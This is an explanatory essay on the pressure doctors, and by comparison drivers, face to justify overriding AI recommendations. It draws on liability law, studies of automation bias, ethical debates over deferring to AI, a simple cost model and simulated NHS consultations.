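# The pressure to justify overriding an AI recommendation in medicine and driving

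## What it means to have to justify an override

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate risks and suggest treatments, and carmakers use it to steer and brake. In many of these uses, a person makes the final decision. A *recommendation* is an AI output that proposes a diagnosis, treatment or action, which a person may accept or reject. An *override* is a person's decision to act differently from what the AI recommended or was doing. They are free to override the AI, but a patient, an employer or a court may later ask why they did. People who follow the AI tend to be asked to explain their decision less often.

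*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an article in the medical journal *The BMJ*, describes an ordinary thyroid appointment. An endocrinologist (a specialist in glands and hormones) examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule, or small lump. The endocrinologist judges it to be a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

A clinician who accepts the flag treats the nodule as a possible cancer and would normally order a biopsy, in which a needle draws out cells for testing. If the clinician's first reading was correct, the patient undergoes an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. But the clinician has little to explain at the time, because the flag is a reason for the biopsy.

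Overriding the recommendation takes more work than following it. According to Toro-Tobon and colleagues, the clinician would have to provide documentation, reassurance, and a justification for going without the biopsy, all before anyone knows who was right. The risk also continues after the appointment, because if the algorithm was correct, the patient has an untreated cancer and the clinician may be liable for the delay.

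An override can also be hard to justify. The endocrinologist can point to features on the ultrasound image that suggest a cyst, but may be unable to find out which features led the tool to the opposite result. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review (a survey that maps the research on a topic), repeatedly found the worry that clinicians struggle to contest an AI's output, or to justify what they did with it, when they cannot see how the AI reached it.

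### The clinician as the last safeguard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, an arrangement often called "clinician in the loop", a phrase from engineering. Toro-Tobon and colleagues use the thyroid case to introduce a broader objection to this arrangement. They argue that it rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians already short of time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. In their view, it also shifts responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, who become its final guarantors.

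How much responsibility the clinician bears for checking an AI's output depends on the tool. Regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as medical device software, but many of the risk scores in emergency departments are local products that no regulator oversees. The general-purpose chatbots that family doctors use are often unregulated too. A busy clinician's review may be the only check on a given output from these unregulated tools. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which the FDA or national accreditation laboratories can do some of the checking, hospitals must do some, and much is left to the individual provider.

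Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Who's really in the loop?* that time pressure, institutional constraints and over-trust in machines often reduce the review to a cursory approval. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, which names four things a clinician needs before human judgment can protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. The pressure to justify an override mostly affects the authority to challenge. A hospital's policy may give clinicians full authority to reject a recommendation, but they have less in practice if each rejection requires a note in the file and an awkward conversation.

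Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, appear to take the opposite position. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI increasingly matches or beats doctors at diagnosis, but hold that human clinicians must stay accountable for treatment decisions. They argue that no AI, however accurate, can take over the tasks of weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome.

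The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The endocrinologist may well owe the patient an explanation of the biopsy decision, which is the responsibility Parsons and Rodman want humans to keep. That duty doesn't require the endocrinologist to guarantee that the tool works, which is the burden Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to. The two tend to be hard to separate in an override, because a clinician who explains why this patient needs no biopsy will usually also have to explain why the software was wrong.

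### Who can ask, and what they can do about the answer

A *justification* consists of the reasons a person gives, or expects to have to give, for a decision. Expecting to give reasons matters as much as giving them, because the expectation can change a decision even if nobody later questions it.

*Accountability* means being answerable to someone who can ask for reasons and impose consequences. Patients can complain or find another doctor, employers can discipline a clinician, and a medical board can restrict a licence. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, and argues that health systems often fail to settle who carries which responsibility for a clinical AI system. A clinician can therefore give reasons that satisfy one party and still face consequences from another.

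*Liability*, the form of accountability that courts deal with, is legal responsibility to compensate for harm. In medicine it usually arises through *negligence*, where the patient has to show that the clinician's conduct fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. The *standard of care* is what a reasonably careful practitioner would do in the same circumstances. English courts use the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, which asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the clinician did. Two careful doctors can therefore make opposite choices and both meet the standard. An override is not negligent merely because the AI turned out to be right, and following an AI is no defence in itself. It is much less settled whether a court should treat the AI's recommendation as evidence of what a careful practitioner would have done. *Avoiding the AI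 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2025), a British white paper on AI decision support, describes the recommendation's legal weight as unclear.

With two possible decisions and two possible truths about the nodule, the thyroid case can end in four ways.

| | The AI was right: the nodule is cancer | The AI was wrong: the nodule is a benign cyst |
|---|---|---|
| **The clinician follows the AI and orders a biopsy** | The biopsy finds the cancer. The patient and colleagues have little reason to ask anything, though a medical board that reviewed the file could still want to see the clinician's reasoning. | The patient has a biopsy for nothing. The patient may ask why, an employer may ask if such biopsies become common, and a court may ask if the procedure caused an injury. |
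| **The clinician overrides the AI and orders no biopsy** | Treatment starts late. The patient, colleagues, the employer, the medical board and a court can all ask why the clinician went against the warning. | The patient avoids a needless biopsy. The patient, or a colleague who sees the flag, can still ask for an explanation at the time. Later questions are unlikely. |

A clinician who overrides the AI has to explain the decision whatever the outcome, even when the override was correct. A clinician who follows the AI mostly has to explain when something goes wrong, and can then cite the AI's flag in defense. If a clinician overrides a flag and misses a cancer, the flag is evidence against them. Lawton and colleagues point out that if a clinician rejects a recommendation and the patient comes to harm, the reason for the rejection is an obvious line of questioning in cross-examination.

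Lawton and colleagues stress that under current law clinicians are likely to be liable whether they follow the AI or override it, and so risk becoming a "liability sink" that absorbs the blame for errors they could not control. A clinician who overrides the AI can be accused of ignoring a warning, while one who follows it can be accused of trusting a machine too readily. Clinicians who find the first accusation harder to answer have a reason to follow the AI that is unrelated to the patient's condition.

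### A duty to give reasons and a pressure to have them ready

A clinician has a formal duty to justify an override when a law, a regulator or an employer requires reasons and can penalise a clinician who has none. Even without such a rule, a clinician feels pressure to justify an override whenever they start to work out, before deciding, what to say if someone asks.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the 71 boards that license and regulate doctors in the United States, set out something close to a formal duty to justify overrides in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Under its guidance, a physician who departs from an AI's proposed treatment should document the rationale and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly. The report is nonbinding, as a commentary on the legal site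 JD Supra notes, but a careful doctor has reason to read it as a sign of what a board might expect.

The FSMB holds, as a matter of professional principle, that physicians who follow an AI recommendation should also be prepared to give a rationale, and that the record should show how they used the output. A physician who implements a recommendation without a rationale may fall short of the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

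The two demands are still unequal, because the FSMB sets a test for disagreeing with a recommendation and no comparable test for agreeing. It says the reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the recommendation would not uphold the standard of care, which can be hard to show. If many careful endocrinologists would biopsy a nodule that a tool had flagged as suspicious, a biopsy would meet the standard of care even if the clinician thought it pointless. On a strict reading, a clinician who merely believes that leaving the nodule alone is the better of two acceptable options has no approved reason to disagree.

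Properly justifying agreement with an AI would also take a lot of work. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, describes the steps needed to check an AI-written medical answer. The physician has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, that the AI interpreted them correctly, and finally that its conclusion follows from the combined evidence and suits the patient. Ashoo, a physician, doubts that anyone has time for the last step. If a doctor skips all of these steps and accepts the answer, the chart will usually look normal. Doctors therefore face little pressure to justify agreement, even though they have a formal duty to do so, while the pressure to justify an override can be strong even where no rule requires it.

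### Failing to notice an error and choosing not to contest it

Clinicians follow bad recommendations for at least two reasons. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output without checking it adequately, usually without noticing. *Conscious deference* is following an AI recommendation despite thinking it inferior, because disagreeing would be harder to defend. An endocrinologist with automation bias sees the flag, stops examining the image and comes to believe that the nodule is probably cancer. One who consciously defers still thinks it is a cyst but orders the biopsy anyway. The patient has the same biopsy in either case, and the notes may be identical.

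Clinicians are most tempted to defer to an AI recommendation when it is plausible. Lawton and colleagues expect that AI outputs will seldom be obviously wrong, so a clinician who disagrees will more often face advice that seems second-best but defensible. Doctors who would refuse to follow an absurd recommendation might still accept a slightly worse treatment to protect themselves, since no colleague would criticise it.

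The experimental evidence is stronger for automation bias, and some of it suggests that the usual remedies, such as training, may not help. Ashoo describes a randomised trial, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, of physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who saw error-prone AI answers scored 76% for accuracy, against 90% in the control group, and neither the training nor access to standard medical references made a difference to the bias.

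Another remedy is to have clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports on a randomised study in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps, from 90% to 60%, then 50% and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Just 12.5% of them mentioned the decline unprompted, and the share rose to no more than 37.5% when the researchers asked about it directly. Forming a view first did not improve performance, and in the final block the physicians who did so scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

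That study tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems would. It is also weak evidence about conscious deference, because most of the physicians did not report any decline in the AI's performance, which suggests they missed it, and a laboratory exercise gives them little reason to fear a lawsuit.

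The distinction between missing an error and consciously deferring to the AI matters most when choosing a remedy. Training, cognitive forcing and warnings about reliability all aim to help a clinician notice an error, but a clinician who consciously defers has already noticed it. Better training might make that clinician more confident that the nodule is a cyst without reducing the burden of disagreeing with the AI.

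To reduce deference, a hospital would have to change the burden of justifying an override. Lawton and colleagues propose that health organisations state explicitly what clinicians should do when they disagree with an AI, and that for now the tools should supply information, such as risk scores, without recommending a treatment. Clinicians would then have no recommendation to override. These measures would do little for a clinician who has not noticed any reason to disagree with the AI.

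### Why driving is a useful comparison

A driver who supervises an automated car may have a few seconds to brake or take the wheel, which leaves little time to consider how the choice would sound to an insurer or a judge. Unlike a doctor in a clinic, the driver writes no note and consults no colleague. The driver usually has to answer questions only after a crash, when any record of the moment comes from the car's data and doesn't include the driver's reasons. The same four outcomes are possible as in the clinic, because the driver may intervene or hold back and the car may be right or wrong. But the endocrinologist can think about how to explain the decision before making it, while the driver mostly has to put an explanation together afterwards. If people judge a driver's mistaken override as harshly as a doctor's, the paperwork and deliberation specific to medicine cannot be the only reason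 for the harshness.

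## Arguments about who owes an explanation

Ethicists disagree about whether clinicians should have to explain overriding an AI's recommendation when they can usually follow one without explanation. They mostly argue about what to do when a clinician and an AI disagree, but each answer also affects who has to give reasons, and to whom.

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) describe three approaches to handling such disagreement. Under the deference approach the clinician follows the AI, under the overruling approach the clinician makes the final decision, and under the second opinion approach another doctor helps to decide. They think each approach can sometimes be right but none works as a general rule.

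### Deferring to the system

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* (2021), the philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt the opinion of an expert in such scans, who knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If an AI outperforms the expert in every way that the expert outperforms the practitioner, they argue, it takes over the expert's role, and clinicians are obliged, other things being equal, to align their own verdicts with the AI's.

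Bjerring and Busch state that they are writing about future systems. They cite a study of eye scans in which an AI had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists. The gap shrank considerably once the clinicians could also use the patient's history and notes. Bjerring and Busch set this aside because they assume that future systems will have more information than any doctor.

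On this view, a clinician who departs from the AI's recommendation has to explain why. Bjerring and Busch accept that a doctor may have practical know-how that no one can build into an AI, and suggest that this might be why the doctor can be "excused" from following the recommendation. But people need excuses for failing to do what they ought to do, so a doctor who overrides the AI is presumed to be at fault.

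A doctor who follows the AI does not have to justify doing so, but may still be unable to explain the decision to the patient, which is the main concern of Bjerring and Busch's paper. If nobody can tell why a system recommended a treatment, the doctor cannot share the reasons and the patient cannot weigh them. Bjerring and Busch conclude that following such systems conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient decide together using shared information.

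The deference they describe is also different from conscious deference, because their ideal clinician comes to believe that the AI is probably right.

Pozzi and colleagues also count Grote and Berens (2020) as supporters of deference, but Grote and Berens support it reluctantly at best. They imagine a clinician who is confident that a patient has one skin disease, while an algorithm diagnoses another with about equal confidence. They think deferring would be reasonable, especially for a novice, because the algorithm has probably learned from many experts. But they add that a clinician who cannot examine how an algorithm reached its result lacks proper grounds for deferring to it. They also worry that clinicians will defer because the algorithm's answer gives them a ready-made justification.

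### Letting the clinician overrule

Support for the overruling approach comes mostly from laws and guidelines. Pozzi and colleagues quote several, including the European Union's AI Act, guidance from the World Health Organization and a 2024 statement by the American Medical Association, which wants a human to be able to override an AI's output in nearly all medical decisions. The approach rests on the idea that a person must remain in control of a decision to be morally responsible for it. Philosophers first developed this idea in debates about automated weapons.

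A clinician who makes the final decision is accountable for the outcome whether they follow the AI or override it, so in principle both choices need a reason. Pozzi and colleagues object that, in practice, the guidelines do not specify when a clinician should override. The clinician is free to do so but has to guess which reasons an employer or a court would later accept. In 2024, the US medical boards' federation proposed a demanding test that would settle this, which is whether following the AI would breach the standard of care.

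### Calling in a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, start from a disagreement between two doctors. They treat the doctors as peers, equally well placed to judge the question, and hold that a peer's contrary opinion should lower a doctor's confidence in their own. The doctor in charge may still reject the colleague's opinion but has to justify doing so. The two can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence.

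An AI cannot exchange arguments with a doctor, because nothing the doctor argues will change its output. Kempt and Nagel doubt that current methods of explaining AI will solve this. LIME, for example, estimates which features of the input most influenced a result. This gives doctors something to interpret, but their own assumptions affect the interpretation. So a doctor cannot ignore the AI's diagnosis, because it was meant to check theirs, and cannot argue with it either. Kempt and Nagel describe this as a shift in the burden of proof towards the doctor.

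Kempt and Nagel's solution is a "rule of disagreement". If an AI's diagnosis contradicts the doctor's initial diagnosis, another doctor has to give a second opinion. If the AI agrees, nobody has to do anything more. They compare a disagreement with the AI to a case where a doctor asks a respected colleague for an opinion and gets a contrary diagnosis, but the colleague dies before they can discuss it. They argue that the doctor should not simply adopt the diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

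In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist would explain the override to another doctor, who could reply, and two people would support the decision to skip the biopsy. Kempt and Nagel admit that the rule gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive, and that it assumes a second doctor is available. The rule would also make overriding the AI slower than agreeing with it, since the endocrinologist would have to consult a second doctor only when disagreeing with the AI.

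Kempt and Nagel discuss an objection from Braun and colleagues, who argue that AI does not shift the burden of proof, because diagnosis is always uncertain and doctors weigh an AI's output as they would any other evidence. Kempt and Nagel reply that a second opinion is a peer's assessment and should not count as one more piece of evidence. That reply is hard to reconcile with their own argument that an AI cannot be a peer. They treat the AI's output as confirming evidence when it agrees with the doctor, and it is unclear why it should be more than evidence when it disagrees. Doctors often repeat or discount a laboratory result that does not fit the patient, and they can do so without consulting a colleague.

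### A patient with a small clot in the lung

Pozzi and colleagues test all three approaches on an invented case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung. Up to 30% of people with an untreated embolism die, but one this small may not need treatment. The usual drugs, blood thinners, can cause dangerous bleeding. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

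The hospital has used PE-TER, an AI that is also fictional, for more than five years, and its treatment advice is about as good as human clinicians' advice. PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drug and monitor the patient closely.

Pozzi and colleagues argue against deferring to PE-TER because PE-TER and Dr Parker rely on different information. PE-TER can compare the patient with many similar ones, while Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, and has heard the patient's worries about blood thinners after bad experiences with them. A good overall record does not make PE-TER an authority whose advice should replace all other evidence.

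This is a good argument against deferring to most systems now in use, but it does not refute Bjerring and Busch. The obligation they describe applies to an AI that is better than doctors, and PE-TER is only as good as they are. The case is also less balanced than it first appears, because Pozzi and colleagues stipulate that PE-TER can tailor its advice to patients at high risk of bleeding, then suppose that it compared this patient with generally healthy ones. That comparison would be a mistake, and few supporters of deference would want Dr Parker to follow advice based on it.

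They object that the overruling approach encourages an all-or-nothing choice. Dr Parker might do better to let PE-TER's advice partly change her mind, and prescribe a short course of blood thinners with a lower risk of bleeding. They also warn that overriding a reliable machine can be dangerous, citing the 2015 crash of the Smiler roller coaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park. Five people suffered serious injuries after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They concede that researchers have barely studied comparable cases in medicine.

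The roller coaster example shows that a power to override needs some limits, which supports Pozzi and colleagues' complaint about vague guidelines. Their all-or-nothing objection is weaker, because a clinician who is free to reject a recommendation is also free to adopt part of it. The compromise would not spare Dr Parker an explanation either. Pozzi and colleagues hold that she would not be overruling PE-TER by prescribing the short course, but she would still be departing from its recommendation. If the clot grew, the patient's family could ask why she gave less than the full dose.

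They reject the second opinion approach for this patient mainly because treatment for an embolism has to start promptly. They add that a second doctor might propose a third treatment, and that two doctors who agree with each other would still disagree with PE-TER. Time is a serious concern in an emergency department at night, but much less so for a thyroid nodule. The last point misses the purpose of Kempt and Nagel's rule, which is to have people who can give reasons take responsibility for the decision, even if the system's recommendation still differs.

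The paper is most useful on what a clinician and an AI can disagree about. They may have different evidence, as when Dr Parker has examined the patient and PE-TER has only a scan and a file. They may weigh the same evidence differently, such as an old bleed. They may agree on the diagnosis but not the treatment. They may also differ over values. A full dose guards against a dangerous clot and monitoring guards against a dangerous bleed, so each choice is cautious about a different risk.

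An explanation that addresses one of these disagreements may be useless for another. If Dr Parker and PE-TER had different evidence, she can record what she saw that PE-TER did not have. If they weighed the evidence differently, she has to explain why the old bleed matters so much in this patient, and she may be unable to find out how much weight PE-TER gave it. If the disagreement is about values, the best reason may be what the patient wants, and PE-TER's accuracy would not count against that. Pozzi and colleagues add that if Dr Parker and PE-TER agree on the diagnosis but not on the treatment, she has to tell the patient about the embolism even if she plans not to treat it.

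Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement between a clinician and an AI, and that clinicians should often treat a disagreement as a sign of real uncertainty. A clinician might then gather more evidence, repeat a test, adjust a dose or refer the patient to another specialist. This is sensible clinical advice, but it offers little help to a doctor who fears having to defend an override. Pozzi and colleagues criticise the overruling guidelines for not specifying when an override is appropriate, but their own proposal doesn't specify this either.

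### Whether agreement also needs a reason

Pozzi and colleagues also criticise all three approaches for treating agreement between a clinician and an AI as unproblematic. Two of them, Jongsma and Sand, had made this point four years earlier in *Agree to disagree* (2022), a reply to Kempt and Nagel. They argued that the burden of justification is symmetrical, so a doctor also needs a reason to accept an AI's confirmation.

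Jongsma and Sand argue that two parties can reach the same conclusion by coincidence, or for different reasons, and both can be wrong. Two doctors can discover this by comparing their reasoning, but a doctor cannot do this with an opaque AI. So if disagreement with an AI requires a second doctor, they argue, agreement does too. Every case would then need another doctor, the AI would save no time, and hospitals would have good grounds to reject the rule of disagreement.

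The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. A doctor can have a duty to give a reason for agreeing without having a duty to call a colleague, since a note such as "irregular margin, matches the AI's flag" would give a reason. Kempt and Nagel also have a good practical reason to focus on disagreements. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 64% of cases and both be wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time. When they disagree, either is equally likely to be right, so a hospital with few doctors to spare should have them review the disagreements.

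The 94% figure depends on the mistakes being unrelated. If the doctor looks at the AI's answer first and is drawn towards it, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Kempt and Nagel's rule therefore works only if doctors reach a diagnosis before consulting the AI. Kempt and Nagel require this but cannot guarantee it, and they regard over-reliance as an imminent risk.

A stronger argument for making clinicians justify overrides more fully applies when a validated system is right more often than they are. When the two disagree, the clinician is more likely to be wrong. Requiring reasons would discourage overrides based on habit or overconfidence while still allowing those with good reasons. It would take little time, because clinicians would not have to explain the many decisions in which they agree with the system.

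*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, argues that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors with or without AI. According to Medical Economics, the essay cites data from medicine and other fields suggesting that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together. Human corrections would then make care worse on average. If so, a hospital should prevent clinicians from overriding the AI, rather than ask them to justify doing so. Two of the three authors named in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health technology executive Neal Khosla, work in industries that could profit from a shift to care by AI alone. The third is the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel.

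Hospital data on real overrides give the accuracy argument some support. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, the condition in Dr Parker's case. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged an embolism and 97% of the time when it found none. In some cases they diagnosed an embolism against the AI's advice. In 54% of the later scans of such cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed within 30 days that there was no embolism.

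Some of those overrides were probably mistakes. The figure cannot show how many, because treatment can clear a clot within 30 days and because patients who have a second scan may not be typical.

The same data also show a weakness in requiring explanations only for disagreement. Some radiologists rejected half of the embolisms the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. This rule would require many explanations from the first group and almost none from the second, even though a radiologist who accepts nearly everything may not be checking at all. It also would not have caught most physicians in the heart-sound study described earlier, who failed to report that their AI had become much less reliable.

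Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also found that radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and only 12% by the second year. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have tired of disagreeing with it. A hospital can't tell which from agreement rates alone, but it would have a better chance if radiologists had briefly noted why they agreed.

The best argument against holding overrides to a stricter standard than agreements is that doing so counts the AI's accuracy twice. A clinician who knows that a system is usually right should become less sure of their own view when the system disagrees. If they remain confident after that adjustment, demanding extra proof because the system is usually right counts its record a second time. This argument fails for clinicians who do not adjust for the record or who overrate themselves. Even so, a system's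 accuracy is a reason to change one's mind, and does not by itself justify punishing an override more severely than an equally harmful agreement.

### How unequal costs change a decision

A short calculation can illustrate how such a difference in punishment would affect an imaginary clinician who minimises expected losses. It does not measure how real clinicians behave.

The clinician has to choose between their own option and the AI's, and exactly one of the two is right. Let *p* be the clinician's confidence in their own option after seeing the AI's advice, so the AI's option is right with probability 1 − *p*. Choosing the wrong option causes the patient harm, which is set at 1. If an override leads to harm, the clinician also faces a penalty *k*, which could stand for a complaint, a lawsuit or damage to their reputation. If agreeing with the AI leads to harm, the penalty is *m*. The burden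 of explaining an override is *d*, and it applies even when the override turns out to be right.

An override is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)(1 + *k*) + *d*. Following the AI is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p*(1 + *m*). The clinician follows the AI when that is cheaper:

*p*(1 + *m*) < (1 − *p*)(1 + *k*) + *d*

Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p*(2 + *k* + *m*) < 1 + *k* + *d*, and therefore:

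*p* < (1 + *k* + *d*) / (2 + *k* + *m*)

If there are no penalties and explaining takes no time or effort, the right-hand side is one half. The clinician then picks whichever option seems more likely to be right, which is also best for the patient. A higher *k* or *d* raises the threshold, so the clinician gives up options they think are better.

Suppose a clinician thinks option A has an 80% chance of being right and option B a 20% chance, and the AI recommends B. The clinician should choose A for the patient's sake. If *m* and *d* are both zero, following the AI has an expected loss of 0.8 and overriding it has an expected loss of 0.2(1 + *k*). The two are equal when *k* is 3. Above that, the clinician chooses B, which raises the patient's risk of harm from 20% to 80%. If having to explain an override adds a loss of 0.1, the clinician chooses B once *k* exceeds 2.5.

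Less confident clinicians defer to the AI at much lower penalties. The table shows the penalty above which a clinician gives up their own option, assuming no penalty for harm that follows agreement with the AI (*m* = 0).

| Confidence in own option | Explaining costs nothing (*d* = 0) | Explaining costs a tenth of the patient's harm (*d* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 1.33 | 1 |
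| 80% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 7 |

A penalty of 3 means that the clinician minds being blamed three times as much as harming the patient. This can be plausible in minor decisions, because *k* is measured relative to the harm to the patient, which may be small. A formal complaint can take up months of a doctor's time even if the patient only took an unnecessary drug for a few days. Clinicians may therefore be most likely to defer to the AI in minor decisions and close calls. Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how the legal part of *k* compares with *m*.

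Overriding an AI recommendation takes effort even before a clinician writes down the reasons. Lange, who co-wrote a March 2026 paper in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that disagreeing with a fluent system whose advice sounds reasonable takes considerable mental effort, especially on a busy shift. Lange wants the system to display its uncertainty so that clinicians do not have to second-guess a tool that sounds certain, which would help them estimate *p* more accurately. A rule requiring written reasons would raise *d* but might also improve the decision, and hospitals that have tried such rules provide some evidence on both effects.

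Penalties for following bad advice push in the opposite direction. If *m* rises from 0 to 1 and *d* is zero, a clinician who is 80% confident defers to the AI only when *k* exceeds 7. If *k* and *m* are equal and explaining costs nothing, the confidence needed to override stays at one half, however large the penalties are. The strongest practical argument for symmetry is that equal penalties do not push the clinician away from the option they think is better for the patient.

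Calling Kempt and Nagel's second doctor takes time, which raises *d*, but the colleague's support may make an override easier to defend, which lowers *k*. At 80% confidence, a call that raises *d* by 0.1 makes overriding easier overall only if it lowers *k* by more than 0.5. The colleague might also change the clinician's mind, which could matter more than either effect.

A penalty on overrides can help patients when clinicians are overconfident. If a clinician claims to be 80% sure when disagreeing with an AI but is right only 40% of the time, patients would be better off if the clinician followed the AI, and a penalty above 3 would make the clinician do so. The same penalty would also stop a colleague from overriding who claims to be 80% sure and is right 80% of the time. Showing both clinicians their past results would correct the first one's overconfidence and leave the second free to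 override.

The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, which they seldom are. In the thyroid case, a missed cancer is usually worse than a needless biopsy. If it were nine times worse, a clinician who cared only about the patient would order the biopsy unless they were more than 90% sure that the nodule was a cyst. An endocrinologist who is 80% sure and follows the flag may therefore be protecting the patient, and an observer who knows only how sure they were cannot conclude that they acted from fear of blame.

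### Expecting doctors to know when to trust an AI

The calculation also assumes that clinicians can put a reliable number on their own confidence. In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article, Shefali Patil of the University of Texas at Austin and Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers of Johns Hopkins describe the pressure on doctors to do something close to that. They argue that health organisations expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors while making them responsible for deciding when to override it or defer to it, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Myers calls the result "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

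In an interview in Texas McCombs' *Doctors Need Better Guidance on AI*, Patil says that doctors have to explain any mistake they make without the AI's recommendation and also take the blame for the AI's mistakes. Patil adds that doctors have no control over which systems their hospital buys.

This complaint differs from the worry about unequal penalties. Suppose that *k* and *m* are both 3 and explaining costs nothing. A clinician who is 80% confident still chooses their own option, so the patient is no worse off, but the penalties raise the clinician's expected cost from 0.2 to 0.8. Equal penalties can therefore make the job much harder to bear without distorting the decision. Patil and colleagues expect the strain to cause burnout and second-guessing, and then more mistakes, but they have not shown this in doctors who use AI. Patil says the link between second-guessing and poor decisions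 comes from general research on organisations, which the team is extending to medicine.

Their proposals mostly concern the accuracy of a doctor's confidence. Hospitals would give doctors checklists and guidelines for assessing AI advice, let them practise in simulations, and track which uses of AI lead to good results. Following a checklist might also make it easier for a doctor to defend accepting or overriding the AI's advice, but only if the hospital accepted that defence when something went wrong. Patil told Texas McCombs that administrators do not currently get the feedback from clinicians needed for such tracking. Without it, a doctor who feels 80% sure that an AI is wrong will seldom learn how often that feeling is correct.

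## What clinicians and patients say about disagreeing with an AI

Clinicians who doubt an AI's recommendation may never learn whether they were right. In interviews, many describe self-doubt and a fear of blame when they disagree with the AI, though some report neither. Most of those interviewed were reacting to a simulated system or imagining a future one.

### Shared CAIRE's simulated consultations

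The most detailed accounts come from Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), a project by the University of York and Bradford Teaching Hospitals, and the research behind the white paper by Lawton and colleagues. The team recruited 21 National Health Service (NHS) doctors, from trainees with two years in their specialty to consultants. Each doctor held three consultations with actors playing the patients, 63 in all. An AI tool appeared inside what looked like an ordinary electronic patient record, but the researchers had written its outputs in advance. According to the University of York's *Doctor Says No* (2024), the doctors learned this only afterwards, so they believed they were disagreeing with a real AI.

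In three of the six scenarios the doctor had to decide whether to start a patient on insulin, and in the other three whether to advise a caesarean section. The team decided in advance how good the AI's advice would be.

| | Insulin | Caesarean |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinical guidance is clear and the AI agrees with it** | A lorry driver | A social media influencer |
| **Clinical guidance is clear and the AI contradicts it** | A pregnant woman | A woman whose earlier baby was premature |
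| **The right choice is ambiguous and the AI gives only one option** | A patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | A woman with a traumatic earlier birth |

The consultations also came in six formats. One had no AI. In three others, the AI gave the doctor a recommendation, information such as risk scores, or both. In the last two, the AI talked to the patient first. It then either reached a decision with the patient for the doctor to approve, or passed the conversation and a recommendation to the doctor, who saw the patient as usual.

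Several doctors found it unpleasant to disagree with an AI. The AI advised one doctor to recommend a vaginal birth, against clinical guidance, and the doctor said this "made me second guess myself quite a lot". Another felt guilty for perhaps not knowing enough and feared that the AI had "exposed" this, but still disagreed with it. A third felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin and, without the AI, would probably have stayed with lifestyle changes.

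Lawton and colleagues use the third doctor's remark to illustrate "algorithmic deference", their term for following an AI's advice under pressure even when it may not be the best option. But the doctor was treating the lorry driver, and in that scenario the AI agreed with clinical guidance, so the pressure may have pushed the doctor towards the better treatment. A doctor who was "bewildered" by the AI's output and lost confidence in the consultation was also treating the lorry driver, so discomfort at disagreeing with an AI doesn't show that the AI is wrong.

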